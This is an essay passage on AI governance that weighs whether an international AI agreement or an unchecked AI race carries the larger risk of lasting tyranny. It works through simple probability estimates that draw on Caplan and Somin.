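*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that neither concentrating AI nor spreading it widely is automatically safe. Anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment also has to explain why attempts to correct abuses would fail. People who fear a treaty therefore need to explain why its members could not repeal it or leave, and people who fear a race need to explain why other states could not catch up with the winner.

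### Which danger is larger?

Suppose a race has a 10% chance of giving one state or company power that nobody can check, and half of such winners would create a lasting tyranny. The race then has a 5% chance of ending in tyranny. If an agreement cut that risk to 2%, it would reduce the overall danger of tyranny as long as the agreement itself added less than three percentage points of new risk.

Caplan put the chance of lasting global totalitarianism at 25% if the number of countries fell to one. If forming a world state were the only way an agreement could lead to tyranny, the agreement would need more than a 12% chance of becoming one to be more dangerous than a race. If the race had only a 1% chance of producing an unchecked winner, and everything else stayed the same, that threshold would fall to 1.2%.

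Caplan's 25% estimate covers the next thousand years, so it may be too high for an agreement meant to last for decades. Ilya Somin, a law professor who opposes world government, guessed on The Volokh Conspiracy that even under one, the chance of global totalitarianism within a century or two would be far below 50%. The comparison also leaves out loss of control, which is a separate reason to want an agreement.

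The agreement is more likely to be a larger danger than the race if leads in AI remain too short to be decisive, especially if enforcement requires watching ordinary people or the authority has its own army or superintelligence. If a small lead can become overwhelming while dangerous AI still requires thousands of chips, the race is more likely to be the larger danger. Inspectors could then prevent a great deal of harm without watching the public, and member states could keep their own governments and armies.

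Waiting could make an agreement more dangerous. If algorithms keep improving, inspectors will need to watch computers that are more like the ones people have at home.
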